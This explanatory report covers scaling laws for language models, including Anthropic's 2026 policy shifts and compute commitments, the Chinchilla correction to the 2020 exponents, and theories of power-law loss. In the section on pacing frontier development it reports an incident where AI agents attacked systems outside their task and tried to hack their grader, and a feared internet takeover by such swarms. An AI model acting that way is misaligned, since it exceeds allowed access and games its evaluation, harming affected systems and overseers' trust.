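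In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise to pause if safeguards were not ready. This third version separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay development, but only if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The new version also requires regular public reports on risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) links to a redacted report from August.

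Kaplan told *Time* magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors went ahead. This fits the founding argument that a safety group loses the models it needs to study if it falls behind. But it also makes the policy a much weaker limit, because when several companies are close together, each can say it isn't clearly ahead, and none has to stop.

### Belief in scaling and the risk of buying too much compute

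In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that he still held the hypothesis of his 2017 "Big Blob of Compute" document, and that it now applied to reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. He cited results from other companies in which scores on mathematics contests rose by a fixed amount each time training time was multiplied by a fixed factor. He said Anthropic saw the same pattern on many other kinds of task. He put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 per cent, and guessed that it would take one to three years.

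This restatement covers much more than the 2020 laws did, and it is harder to test. Patel pointed out that there was no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning. In January, Amodei had also written of a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive abilities, which describes a trend over time. The supercomputing engineer Lockwood compares this to the way the industry reinterpreted Moore's law, about the growth of computing power, so that it could still be said to hold. If a rise in ability from any cause counts as scaling, slower gains from pretraining would no longer be evidence against the idea.

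Patel asked why someone with such expectations was not buying far more compute. Amodei answered that a company has to reserve data centres a year or two before it knows what its customers will pay. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was at an annual rate of about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if Anthropic ordered $1 trillion of compute a year on that assumption, it would go bankrupt if revenue came to only $800 billion, or if it was right about the technology but a year too early.

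He illustrated this with a hypothetical company that buys $100 billion of compute a year. Half of it serves customers, who pay $150 billion, and the other half goes to training and research. The middle row of the table is his example, and the other rows apply the same proportions to weaker and stronger demand.

| Revenue | Compute used to serve customers | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
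| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |

The company does best financially when it has underestimated demand, but then it has little compute left for research. Amodei also gave a reason not to spend everything on training. Raising the research share from 50 to 70 per cent allows a run only 1.4 times as large, which by the 2020 law would lower the loss by less than 2 per cent.

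His caution is therefore compatible with his belief in scaling. The bankruptcy example depends entirely on when customers will pay, which scaling laws don't predict, so anyone who borrows against a forecast of rapid progress could be right about the trend and still get the timing wrong.

Even so, by October Anthropic had taken on very large commitments. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven infrastructure contracts in the securities filing, worth a total of $630 billion. Anthropic can't cancel about 70 per cent of that, or $441 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a lower total, while Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Forlini also reports that the company plans to set up its own data centres and that its success depends on access to compute.

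By Tully's account, Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, whereas at the end of 2025 its revenue was less than 70 cents for each dollar of infrastructure cost. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. At that rate, the $441 billion in contracts equals more than six years of revenue. The payments are for future capacity, so Anthropic does not need the money at once, but its revenue must keep growing quickly. In February, Amodei spoke of supporting hundreds of billions of dollars of compute rather than trillions, and the contracts are within that range.

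In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning that AI would do the work of improving AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

### The calls to pace frontier development

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His first reason was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

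He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and industry agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that the United States seek agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal. The others need governments, partly because the law restricts agreements between competing companies.

Amodei opposed a pause in 2023, and he explains his change of mind by comparing what researchers could have done with extra time then and now. He argues that models in 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. Studying their alignment (whether a system's aims match what its developers intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models have these abilities, so he thinks another year or two to study them could greatly reduce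 the risk. He now argues for slowing down from the 2023 premise that safety research needs capable models.

In the November essay, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The laws would also set speed limits, both to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human help, and to pace frontier development more generally. One such limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to improve its successors. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14 as an experiment, according to The Straits Times.

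Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January and moved staff to security, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks very substantial, since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay went somewhat further than Mowshowitz expected, because he had understood from the October filing that Anthropic would not pace itself alone.

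The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the waiting period is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken the September proposal to mean slowing to 50, but now thinks it means slowing only to 85, when the driver should stop altogether. He supposes that after self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, much less than the year or two that Amodei says researchers could use. That total leaves out the delays to training and any delay from the proposed laws, but the laws don't exist yet.

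Amodei's reason for slowing AI development follows from Anthropic's founding argument. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it might prefer progress slow enough to make the transition manageable, and it warned that AI could speed up AI research. At the time it treated rapid progress as something to prepare for, but Amodei now thinks governments and companies can and should control the pace. He still calls halting development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed this.

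Anthropic's own waiting period is harder to reconcile with its earlier position. The 2023 essay put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the worst case can be ruled out, and Amodei says self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". But Mowshowitz reads the filing as Anthropic telling investors that its business depends on achieving self-improvement.

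## Model size or more data: the error in the 2020 exponents

The 2020 laws implied that developers should spend most of any additional compute on a larger model, and for two years they did. By early 2022 the largest conventional language models had between 137 billion and 530 billion parameters, but none had been trained on more than about 300 billion tokens. The biggest, Megatron-Turing NLG, was three times the size of GPT-3 but was trained on slightly less text.

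In March 2022 DeepMind published evidence that these models were much too large for the compute spent on them. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) concluded that parameters and training text should grow at about the same rate. With a thousand times the compute, a developer should train a model about 32 times as large on about 32 times as much text. Under the 2020 exponents, the developer would have used 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the text.

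### Three estimates of the best split

DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The team used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

They first trained models of each size four times, with planned run lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found which model had reached the lowest loss. The best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.50.

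For the second estimate, they fixed the compute at nine levels and trained models of many sizes at each. Plotted against model size, the losses at each level formed a valley, because the smallest models could not learn much from their text and the largest had seen too little of it. The team fitted a parabola to each valley and took the model size at its lowest point as the best. This best size grew with compute as C^0.49. They repeated the process on another collection of web text and on computer code, with similar results.

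Finally, they fitted one formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the floor, A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The best split follows from the same kind of balance as in the 2020 derivation. With 6 × N × D fixed, a model 1 per cent larger sees 1 per cent less text, and the changes in the two terms cancel when

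α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

N^α must therefore stay proportional to D^β, and since N × D is proportional to C,

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, both exponents are 0.5. The fit gave 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for text.

When parameters and tokens grow at the same rate, the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. In DeepMind's results, it is about 20. By the first method, a model with 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens, and one with 1 trillion parameters needs 21 trillion.

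### Chinchilla and Gopher

DeepMind had already trained a 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, on 300 billion tokens. The three methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for the same compute. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
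| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (harder reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, five examples given) | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2% | 80.8% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also beat the 63.4 per cent that a group of forecasters had expected the best model to score by June 2023. Because it had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, it took much less compute to run.

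The comparison was not perfectly controlled. The team changed the optimiser, the tokenizer and the mix of training text, and the better optimiser accounted for some of the gain. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put less weight on its lower perplexity than on tests such as MMLU. They also had only two comparable runs at this scale. But in a separate comparison at 10^21 operations, a model of the size they recommended clearly beat one sized according to the 2020 laws. Together with the 400 smaller runs, this is strong evidence that the 2020 advice was wrong.

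### GPT-3's budget under each rule

GPT-3's training took about 3.15 × 10^23 operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations, so the best N for GPT-3's compute is the square root of 3.15 × 10^23/120, or about 51 billion.

| Split of GPT-3's compute | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fit from the 2020 paper | about 500 billion | about 100 billion | 0.2 |
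| GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1 trillion | 20 |

OpenAI therefore came closer to the later rule than its own direct fit did. Training a model of GPT-3's size properly would have taken 3.7 trillion tokens and about 12 times as much compute as OpenAI used, by DeepMind's estimate.

By a rough calculation, the mistake wasted about 40 per cent of GPT-3's training compute. Suppose the exponents α and β are both 0.35, close to published fits. The size term and the data term are then equal at the best split of compute between parameters and tokens. GPT-3 had 3.4 times too many parameters and 3.4 times too few tokens, so its size term was lower than the best by a factor of 3.4^0.35, or about 1.5, and its data term was higher by the same factor. Their sum was about 9 per cent above the minimum. Along the best split, this sum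 falls as C^−0.175, where C is compute, so a well-proportioned model could have reached GPT-3's loss with about 60 per cent of the compute. GPT-3 cost an estimated $5 million, so OpenAI wasted about $2 million. By the same calculation, Megatron-Turing NLG wasted about two-thirds of its compute.

### The contradiction between the 2020 laws

Growing model size and text equally also removes the conflict between the 2020 compute law and data law, which arose because the recommended split added so little text. If text grows as C^0.5, the lowest loss that the data law allows falls as C^−0.048, almost as fast as the C^−0.050 of the compute law. At 20 tokens per parameter, the two laws' predictions cross at about 10^37 petaflop-days instead of 10^4, far beyond any feasible training run.

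The conflict can't arise in DeepMind's 2022 formula. When compute is split optimally between model size and data, both the size and data terms shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so the loss always stays above E + B/D^β, the limit for an infinitely large model. *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* points out that this formula also has a large constant and steeper exponents, whereas the 2020 formula is a pure power law.

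If the crossing resulted from the wrong split between model size and data, there is no longer a reason to treat the loss at that point as an estimate of the irreducible loss of language.

DeepMind's lines also curved slightly. At the highest levels of compute, the best model size grew a little more slowly than the fitted power law predicted, so Hoffmann and colleagues thought they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

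### Causes of the 2020 error

Pearce and Song attribute much of the error to leaving the embedding table out of the parameter count, which distorts the estimate of the best split between model size and data when models are small.

To see why, suppose a model needs 20 tokens for every parameter, including embeddings, and developers make networks deeper in proportion to their width. The number of parameters in the layers then grows as the cube of the width, while the embedding table grows only in proportion to the width.

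- **A very small model** has nearly all its parameters in the table. Doubling the total means doubling the width, which multiplies N, the layer parameters, by 8. The text doubles, so 6 × N × D rises 16-fold. Since 8 = 16^0.75, the best N seems to grow as C^0.75.
- **A very large model** has a negligible share of its parameters in the table. Doubling the total doubles both N and the text, so the compute rises fourfold. Since 2 = 4^0.5, the best N grows as C^0.5.

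Many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters. In models that small, embeddings are a large share of the total. For example, a network with 12 layers of width 768 has 85 million parameters in its layers and 39 million in its embeddings. When Pearce and Song simulated the DeepMind study with small models and left out the embeddings, they got exponents close to the 2020 value of 0.73.

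Porian, Wortsman and colleagues studied the problem experimentally in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They started from the 2020 paper's uncorrected exponent of 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues' own adjustments had lowered it to 0.73. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), a commentary on the dispute, lists the three main causes that Porian and colleagues identified.

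The first was the compute of the output layer, which the 2020 team did not count. This layer turns the network's final numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In a network with two layers of width 128, it does about 16 times as much arithmetic as everything else, so the team left out most of the smallest models' compute. This overlaps with Pearce and Song's explanation, because the output layer uses a table as large as the embedding table.

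The warmup, the 3,000 steps over which the learning rate rose, also put small models at a disadvantage. It used about 1.6 billion tokens, which at 20 tokens per parameter is enough to fully train a model with 79 million parameters. Any smaller model should have finished training before the warmup ended. Short runs of small models therefore looked worse than they needed to, and at low compute the best choice seemed to be an even smaller model trained for longer. The warmup had little effect on large runs, so the best model size appeared to rise more steeply with compute than it does.

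The third cause was that the 2020 team had not tuned the optimiser's settings separately for each scale. With all three corrected, the 2020 method gave almost exactly the DeepMind result.

Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested that the error came from the learning-rate schedule instead. A high learning rate helps a model learn quickly but makes its parameters fluctuate, and the loss falls further when the rate is lowered. To estimate the results of shorter runs, the 2020 team used losses from partway through runs of about 130 billion tokens. The rate had not yet come down at those points, so the losses were higher than those of runs planned to be short. This too would have made the best model size appear to grow too quickly.

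The explanation is reasonable, but Porian and colleagues found that parameters and text grow equally even with a constant learning rate. The decay may have contributed to the error, but it can't have been the main cause. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still gives the older explanation, that the 2020 team extrapolated from early training rather than from finished runs.

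### Was it a bug?

In his July 2026 essay "Scaling Laws, Honestly", Diogo Almeida, who worked on training methods at OpenAI when the laws came out, blamed the error on a "bug". The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 summarised his argument in *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*. Any model stops improving as its learning rate approaches zero, so OpenAI's fixed schedule flattened the curves and made it look as if more text would not help. The 2020 paper said its results were largely independent of the schedule, which Almeida thought was true for a fixed amount of text but not for the unlimited text the law was meant to describe.

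Almeida is right that the 2020 paper's assurance about the schedule was misleading, and developers who trusted it had less reason to look for the problem. But "bug" suggests a coding mistake, and the paper openly described its fixed schedule, warmup and parameter count. It also warned that the team had not tried higher learning rates for short runs. Almeida mainly blames the decay of the learning rate, which was the factor that mattered least in the experiments of Porian and colleagues.

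新智元 went much further and claimed that OpenAI had misled the whole field and wasted a trillion units of computing power. The GPT-3 calculation suggests a real but much smaller loss. The article also reported that French models learn some grammar 50 to 100 times more efficiently than English ones. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* traced that figure to a reader's comment under Almeida's essay. Almeida admitted that he had missed the error at the time, and asked only for a corrective note on the paper.

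### Errors in the correction

The DeepMind paper also had a numerical error. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues partly reconstructed the data behind the formula and fitted the formula again. They found that the published version fitted the data poorly and implied a different ratio from the 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind had used for Chinchilla.

The reported uncertainty was also far too small. DeepMind's second method put the exponent for the best model size between 0.462 and 0.534, while the formula put it between 0.454 and 0.455. According to Epoch AI, which published the work, ranges that narrow would require hundreds of thousands of training runs, and DeepMind had about 400.

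The likely cause was a trivial mistake in the DeepMind team's fitting program, which averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the result so small that further improvements fell below the program's stopping threshold, and it stopped too early. The team acknowledged the mistake. The corrected fit agrees with the other two methods, which strengthens the case for equal growth. Before the correction, the formula had put the best size for Gopher's compute at 40 billion parameters, compared with 67 billion by the first method.

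*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results hold under sizeable changes to the data, and that systematic errors distort them most. This fits the history of the 2020 exponent, where leaving out the embeddings made every small model look smaller than it was. Random errors partly cancel over many runs, but training more small models would not have corrected this error.

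Fitting a scaling law involves many such choices. *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers, 45 of which fitted a power law. Most left out details needed to reproduce the fit. The equation, training set-up and fitting method varied between papers, and each can change the conclusion. Li and colleagues proposed a checklist for authors.

Lilian Weng, a former head of safety research at OpenAI, built a simulation of the effect to accompany her review, *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026). Readers can change the precision of the recorded losses, the amount of noise and the range of the fit, and see how the predictions for larger models change. According to DeepTech深科技's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), small changes to these settings can lead to completely different predictions.

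The fits are delicate because the valleys in DeepMind's second method are nearly flat at the bottom. Suppose again that α and β are 0.35, and that a model's loss is half a nat above the floor. A model 50 per cent larger than the best one, trained on correspondingly less text, has a loss only about 0.005 nats higher. In the 2020 experiments, changing the random start moved the loss by much more, about 0.02 nats. One run per size therefore can't locate the bottom of the valley, so researchers have to rely on the shape of the whole curve. Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* notes that even the parabola is only an approximation near the minimum.

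### Why developers now go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter

Developers soon went beyond the DeepMind ratio as well and used even more text per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. That is more than 90 times the DeepMind ratio and about 1,100 times GPT-3's.

They did so because a ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget, and a company also has to pay to run the model. At about 2N operations per token, a model half the size costs half as much to run. If enough customers use the model, the savings cover the extra training a smaller model needs to reach the same loss. The table shows the trade-off, with both exponents again at 0.35.

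| Model size, relative to the best for training alone | Training text | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Compute per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 times | 100 | 1.25 times | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 16 times | 1,300 | 4.1 times | 1/4 |

A model half the size of Chinchilla would need an extra 1.5 × 10^23 training operations to match it, but would save 70 billion operations on every token in use. The savings would offset the extra training after about 2 trillion tokens. A service that gives 100 million answers a day, each 1,000 tokens long, would reach that total in three weeks.

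A developer can shrink a model this way only up to a point. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* compares model size to the aperture of a telescope and data to the exposure time, and a longer exposure can only partly make up for a smaller aperture. Under the assumptions in the table, a model less than about a seventh of the best size could never reach the same loss, however much text it was trained on. Small models can also store fewer facts. In experiments cited in *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?*, language models stored roughly 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, or about 2 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model.

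## Explanations of why loss follows a power law

Researchers corrected the 2020 exponents by running more experiments, because no theory gave the right values. A theory could also show where the laws should stop holding, as the derivation of the ideal gas law does for gases. Physicists and computer scientists have proposed several theories since 2020. Most attribute the power law to some regularity in the training data, but they differ on which one.

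### Dividing up a data surface

Kaplan and a colleague at Johns Hopkins offered an explanation in April 2020, three months after the scaling paper. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) assumes that a network reduces its data to the features that matter for its task. Photographs may have thousands of pixels each, but if d numbers capture everything relevant about each one, the photographs lie on a d-dimensional surface, or manifold. The correct answer varies smoothly over this surface, and the network uses its parameters to cut the surface into small cells and fit a simple function in each.

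The exponent follows from the size of the cells. If the surface is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the cells have sides of length s, there are s^(−d) cells. With roughly one parameter per cell, s = N^(−1/d). Many networks compute functions made of straight pieces, and a straight piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s². The loss above the floor grows as the square of that error, so

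L − E ∝ s^4 = N^(−4/d).

For d = 8 the exponent is 0.5, and halving the sides of the cells takes 2^8 = 256 times as many parameters and cuts the loss above the floor to a sixteenth. For d = 53 the exponent is 0.075, close to the exponent in the 2020 size law, and halving the sides takes about 9 × 10^15 times as many parameters. Even a modest gain in resolution then takes a vast increase in size, which would explain why the line stays straight for so long.

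To test this, Sharma and Kaplan had one network, the "teacher", generate answers from 2 to 19 inputs and trained other networks to imitate it. They estimated d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the trained networks' internal activations, and it closely matched 4 divided by the measured exponent. When they added the outputs of a three-input teacher and a six-input teacher, the exponent depended only on the larger dimension. They had expected this, because a network can learn the two parts separately. Results from a simple image classifier also fitted the theory well.

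The language model did not fit the prediction that the exponent is 4/d, where d is the dimension. The 2020 size exponent implies a dimension of about 53, but the activations of a small version of GPT-2 gave more than 90, which would make the exponent 0.044. Sharma and Kaplan point out that 4/d is strictly a lower bound on the exponent, since a function with some simple structure is easier to learn than a generic one. Their method of measuring dimension is also unreliable above about 20, and it gave a dimension of only about 7 within a single passage of text.

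The gap is probably wider than it looks, because the theory describes the loss above the floor, while the exponent of 0.076 comes from a fit with no floor. Later fits that include a floor give an exponent of about 0.35, which corresponds to a dimension of 11. The bound still holds for language, but it is too loose to constrain the exponent much.

### Resolution and variance

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Sharma, Kaplan and three researchers at Google, including Bahri and Dyer, extended the argument to the amount of data. If D training examples are scattered over a d-dimensional surface, the distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d). The exponent for data is therefore also proportional to 1/d. Bahri and colleagues call this resolution-limited scaling.

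They distinguish it from variance-limited scaling, which occurs when one resource is far more plentiful than the other. A small model trained on a huge dataset performs close to its limit, and the remaining gap shrinks as 1/D regardless of the data, by the averaging argument behind Kaplan and colleagues' joint formula. For a very wide network trained on few examples, the gap likewise shrinks as 1 divided by the network's width. Experiments on image data tested the first case with networks of about 1,000 parameters and the second with datasets of about 100 examples. The exponents were close to 1 for several architectures.

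An exponent of 1 therefore gives little information about the data. The small exponents of language models need another explanation. Dimension may explain them, but Bahri and colleagues found the relation between exponent and dimension less clear on standard image datasets than in the teacher experiments. They found good evidence that the inputs affect the exponent more than the task does. When they merged the 100 categories of an image collection into fewer, broader ones, the exponent for data stayed the same, but adding noise to the images changed it considerably.

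### A power law in the data's spectrum

Bahri and colleagues also linked the exponent to the data's spectrum. Statisticians can split the variation in a dataset into independent patterns, and the spectrum lists how much of the variation each pattern accounts for, from most to least. In photographs, for example, overall brightness might account for a great deal and the texture of a distant hedge for very little.

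Maloney, Roberts and Sully, all physicists by background, built a full theory on this in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). They found that in a set of small photographs and in Wikipedia text, the amount of variation from the i-th pattern fell roughly as 1/i^(1+α) over a few powers of ten, with no gap between the important patterns and noise.

If a model captures the first n patterns, its loss comes from the ones it has missed:

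1/(n+1)^(1+α) + 1/(n+2)^(1+α) + … ≈ n^(−α)/α.

The loss is then a power law with exponent α. With α = 0.5, going from 100 patterns to 10,000 cuts the loss to a tenth. Maloney and colleagues sum this up as "power-law in, power-law out". The number of patterns a model can use is limited by its number of features (quantities it computes from its input) or its number of training examples, whichever is smaller. Each new pattern takes one more feature and one more example, so the two should grow together, as DeepMind had found for parameters and text.

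The theory also predicts that the power law eventually ends and the loss levels off. Maloney and colleagues generate their data from a finite number of hidden patterns, and the law holds only while the features and the examples are each far fewer than these patterns. They did not know how many hidden patterns natural text has, and no experiment on language models had reached such a plateau.

Their model is much simpler than a Transformer, though. It fits the best weighted sum of a fixed set of random features, whereas real networks learn their features during training. The model also assumes unlimited computation.

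### Skills learned in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues replace the patterns with skills, such as knowing a fact or continuing a sequence of numbers. They assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most frequently used skills first, and that the k-th skill is useful for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+α). The same sum as before shows that when a model has the first n skills, its loss exceeds the floor by an amount proportional to n^(−α).

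If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the exponent for model size is α. If a model needs to see a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it, the rarest skill it can learn from D examples has a frequency proportional to 1/D. So n grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the exponent for data is α/(1+α).

The exponent for data should therefore be smaller than the exponent for size, but in language models it isn't. Given the 2020 size exponent of 0.076, the skill model predicts 0.071 for data, but Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095. In fits to DeepMind's runs, both exponents are around 0.35, whereas the skill model would predict 0.26 for data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the skill model also usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes several alternatives, including one in which the exponents for size and steps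 are equal, but doesn't claim that this one fully describes scaling.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the mechanism on an artificial dataset of 500 small logic tasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each task fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, but the average loss fell smoothly, as predicted. This shows that the mechanism can work when the data have the right structure.

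For real text, they used Pythia, a family of openly available language models whose loss gave a size exponent of 0.083. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would change its parameters in similar ways. If each group is a skill, the group sizes should fall with an exponent of 1.083. The measured exponent was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That is compatible with any size exponent from about 0.04 to 0.44, a range that includes nearly every one reported for language.

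Most tokens also became easier to predict at several model sizes rather than at one. Either most predictions draw on several skills, or learning is gradual and doesn't divide into separate skills. Michaud and colleagues say the assumption that skills are discrete is probably their riskiest.

The surface and skill accounts may both be right, for different kinds of data. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) models a dataset using percolation theory, which describes how randomly linked points form clusters. In one regime the data split into many separate tasks whose sizes follow a power law, and in the other a single large surface dominates.

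### Random walks without power laws

By 2025 many people thought the exponent came from the data. *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) states that scaling laws are primarily a property of datasets, as long as the architecture is general enough. In January 2026, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov tested this view in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* by removing the power laws from the data.

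They joined 8,192 points at random with about 53,000 links. A walker moves repeatedly from one point to a randomly chosen neighbour, and the points it visits form a sequence that a Transformer can learn to predict like text. Each point has about 13 neighbours, all equally likely to come next, so the best possible loss is about 2.6 nats. These sequences contain no power law, because nearly all the points have a similar number of links and the dependence of later steps on earlier ones fades exponentially.

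Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers of different sizes on different amounts of this data. The loss still followed a power law with a floor, which fitted clearly better than an exponential curve. They then made the data more like language in stages, training models first on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before, with probabilities taken from real text, then on text generated by one- and two-layer Transformers, and finally on real web text.

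| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Token pairs from real text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer Transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer Transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The random walks show that loss can follow a power law even when the data does not. The surface explanation doesn't obviously apply either, because the points of a random graph do not lie on a smooth surface. Maloney and colleagues may have found one sufficient cause of scaling laws, but it isn't a necessary one.

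The results are much less damaging to the idea that the data determine the exponent. The exponent for model size halved between the random walks and real text, and the exponent for dataset size fell by nearly as much. One reading is that almost any prediction problem of this kind produces a power law, and the structure of the data determines how steep it is.

Learning a random walk is also a rather special task, since it amounts to filling in a table of probabilities. A program that counted the walker's moves would have an error that falls as 1/D, which is variance-limited scaling. The Transformers' data exponent of 0.75 is closer to that scaling's exponent of 1 than to the exponent for web text. So part of the result may be a kind of power law that Bahri and colleagues had already explained without assuming any special structure in the data. The counting argument does not explain the scaling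 with model size, however. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that training may find good solutions more easily in larger models, or that power laws may develop in the models' internal activations even when the data have none.

The training method also affects the exponent. On web text, the size exponent was about 0.50 with a newer rule for setting the initial parameters and learning rates, and 0.35 with the standard one, although passage length and batch size also differed. Barkeshli and colleagues add that small models often fall short because they are hard to train, not because they lack capacity. With the best possible training method for each size, the power law for size might disappear.

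They also refitted the losses of the six Pythia models that Michaud and colleagues had used. Adding a floor nearly doubled the size exponent, bringing it closer to the value implied by the groups of tokens.

Another theory from 2025 traces the exponent to the network's geometry. A model has to represent far more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere, which is called superposition. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. According to *NeurIPS 2025 Best Paper Runner-up*, a summary of the work, this makes the loss fall as 1/m when superposition is strong, almost regardless of how often each feature occurs. If a model's depth grows with its width, N grows as m³, and the exponent for model size is about 1/3. That is close to the 0.35 in fits with a floor, though the conversion depends on the models' shape.

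### Predicting the exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, came closest to a prediction for actual text. They consider only the exponent for data, and calculate it from two measurable properties of a text:

- **Correlation:** Tokens that are n positions apart are statistically related, and the strength of the relation falls as n^(−β).
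- **Uncertainty:** The next token becomes easier to predict as the reader sees more of the preceding text. The remaining uncertainty, above its floor, falls as n^(−γ) with n tokens of context.

With P tokens of training text, chance fluctuations in the measured correlations are about 1/√P. A model can learn to use a token n positions back only if the correlation is stronger than that, so the usable context grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that range, the loss above the floor falls as

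P^(−γ/(2β)).

For a collection of Wikipedia articles, β is 0.94 and γ is 0.265, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.141. Ten times as much text makes the usable context 3.4 times as long and lowers the loss above the floor by 28 per cent. For a set of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the predicted exponent is 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues trained Transformers on portions of both collections, and the measured slopes agreed with the predictions within the uncertainties over most of the range. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length depends on the amount of data. When they used β and γ to rescale the loss curves for different context lengths, the curves fell on top of one another.

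This is a much stronger test than choosing a dimension or a skill distribution to match a known exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ using language models trained on the largest portions of the same text, so the prediction does not come from the text alone. But different architectures gave consistent values, as did a method that looks up matching passages instead of training a neural network, so γ appears to be a property of the text.

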